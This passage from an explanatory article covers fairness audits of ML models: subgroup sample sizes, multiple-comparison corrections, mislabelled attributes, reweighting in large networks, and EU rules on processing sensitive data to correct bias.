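A developer who looked only at the last column would choose the penalty, which almost eliminated the gap but left the model wrong about the worst group most of the time. That group's accuracy varied widely between runs but is unlikely to be good. Balancing more than doubled the worst group's accuracy but left it well below the average.

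The test data should reflect the people the model will serve, with enough extra examples of small subgroups to measure them separately. If a model is 80% accurate on 50 pictures of dark-skinned women, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a drop of 5 points. With 400 pictures, the margin is about 4 points. Testing the models from before and after the mitigation on the same pictures makes the comparison more precise.

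Large audits have the opposite problem of too many apparent differences. Duong and Conrad point out that the gap between the best and worst subgroup tends to be overestimated when there are many small subgroups. If eight subgroups of 20 people all have a true acceptance rate of 50%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 30 points, on average, between the highest and lowest observed rates. Running many significance tests also makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

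One simple safeguard is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so 20 comparisons give a threshold of 0.25%. This makes real harm harder to detect, so it helps to decide in advance which subgroups matter most and to check any surprising result on new data. An audit should not treat "no significant change" as proof that a small subgroup was not harmed.

### Missing groups and wrong labels

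Some subgroups have no examples in the data, and reweighting cannot add them. Duong and Conrad note that the gaps for these subgroups are undefined, and their measure covers only the subgroups that are present. An audit report should therefore list the missing ones as untested.

If nobody recorded an attribute, a developer can guess it from other information, such as names or postcodes. Duong and Conrad warn that such guesses can be imprecise and introduce new biases.

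Errors in the labels are harder to notice. Suppose a classifier mislabels the gender of 10% of the women and 10% of the men in the 1,000 photographs. It labels 60 dark-skinned people as women, but 15 of them are men, and it labels 5 dark-skinned women as men. If the developer balances the subgroups using these labels, dark-skinned women will appear to make up 25% of the data, but the true figure will be 19.6%. An audit that uses the same classifier will repeat the mistake. Having people check a random sample from each subgroup, especially the subgroups with large weights, would reveal it.

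### Weights that a large network may ignore

If a large network fits its training examples almost perfectly, changing the weights on those examples makes little difference, because an error near zero is still near zero when multiplied by five. Byrd and Lipton raised this doubt about weighting in deep learning in 2019.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues consider this less of a problem for models like CLIP, which see billions of examples only a few times and never fit them all. Their results support this view, although they used the weights to decide which examples to keep. They did so because earlier research had found that this tends to work better than weighting the errors.

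But dropping examples does more harm when the collection is small. Making the photograph subgroups equal this way would leave 50 pictures in each, or 200 in total. The developer could try weights first and compare the weighted model with an unweighted one. If the two make nearly the same predictions, the weights are having little effect, and stopping the training earlier or using stronger regularization may help.

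### Legal access to sensitive data

Joint balancing requires data on several protected attributes, and the law may restrict how that data is used. EU data protection law gives special protection to data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other characteristics. Sex and age are not on that list, so a European developer may find it much easier to check for a gender gap than for a gap affecting women of a particular ethnicity.

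The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them, use such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that rule, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a on 27 July 2026. Providers of other AI systems and models can now use sensitive data for this purpose too, and so can organizations that deploy AI systems. The new article permits this only exceptionally and where strictly necessary, under these conditions:

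- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits re-use of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
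- The developer's records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

For systems that are not high-risk, the possible bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Article 4a does not require developers of these systems to look for bias. The duty to examine high-risk systems for bias has been postponed to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but developers can prepare by using the permission now.

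People disagree about whether the change goes too far. In January 2026, the National Law Review reported, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the strict-necessity test, and the final text does keep it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, still lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. The conditions are meant to stay the same, so the main change is that many more organizations can use the exception.

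The AI Act bans systems that infer people's race from biometric data, which can matter when a collection contains photographs. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data sets, such as images. Labelling skin tone to balance a collection therefore seems to be allowed under that provision, but data protection law still applies.

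The deletion rule could make later audits difficult, because a developer who has corrected a bias must delete the sensitive data but might need the same kind of data again to check the next version of the model. The ban on sharing could also hinder outside auditors. Developers should plan the before-and-after comparison before they collect the data, and keep the subgroup totals and test results as long as these do not identify anyone.
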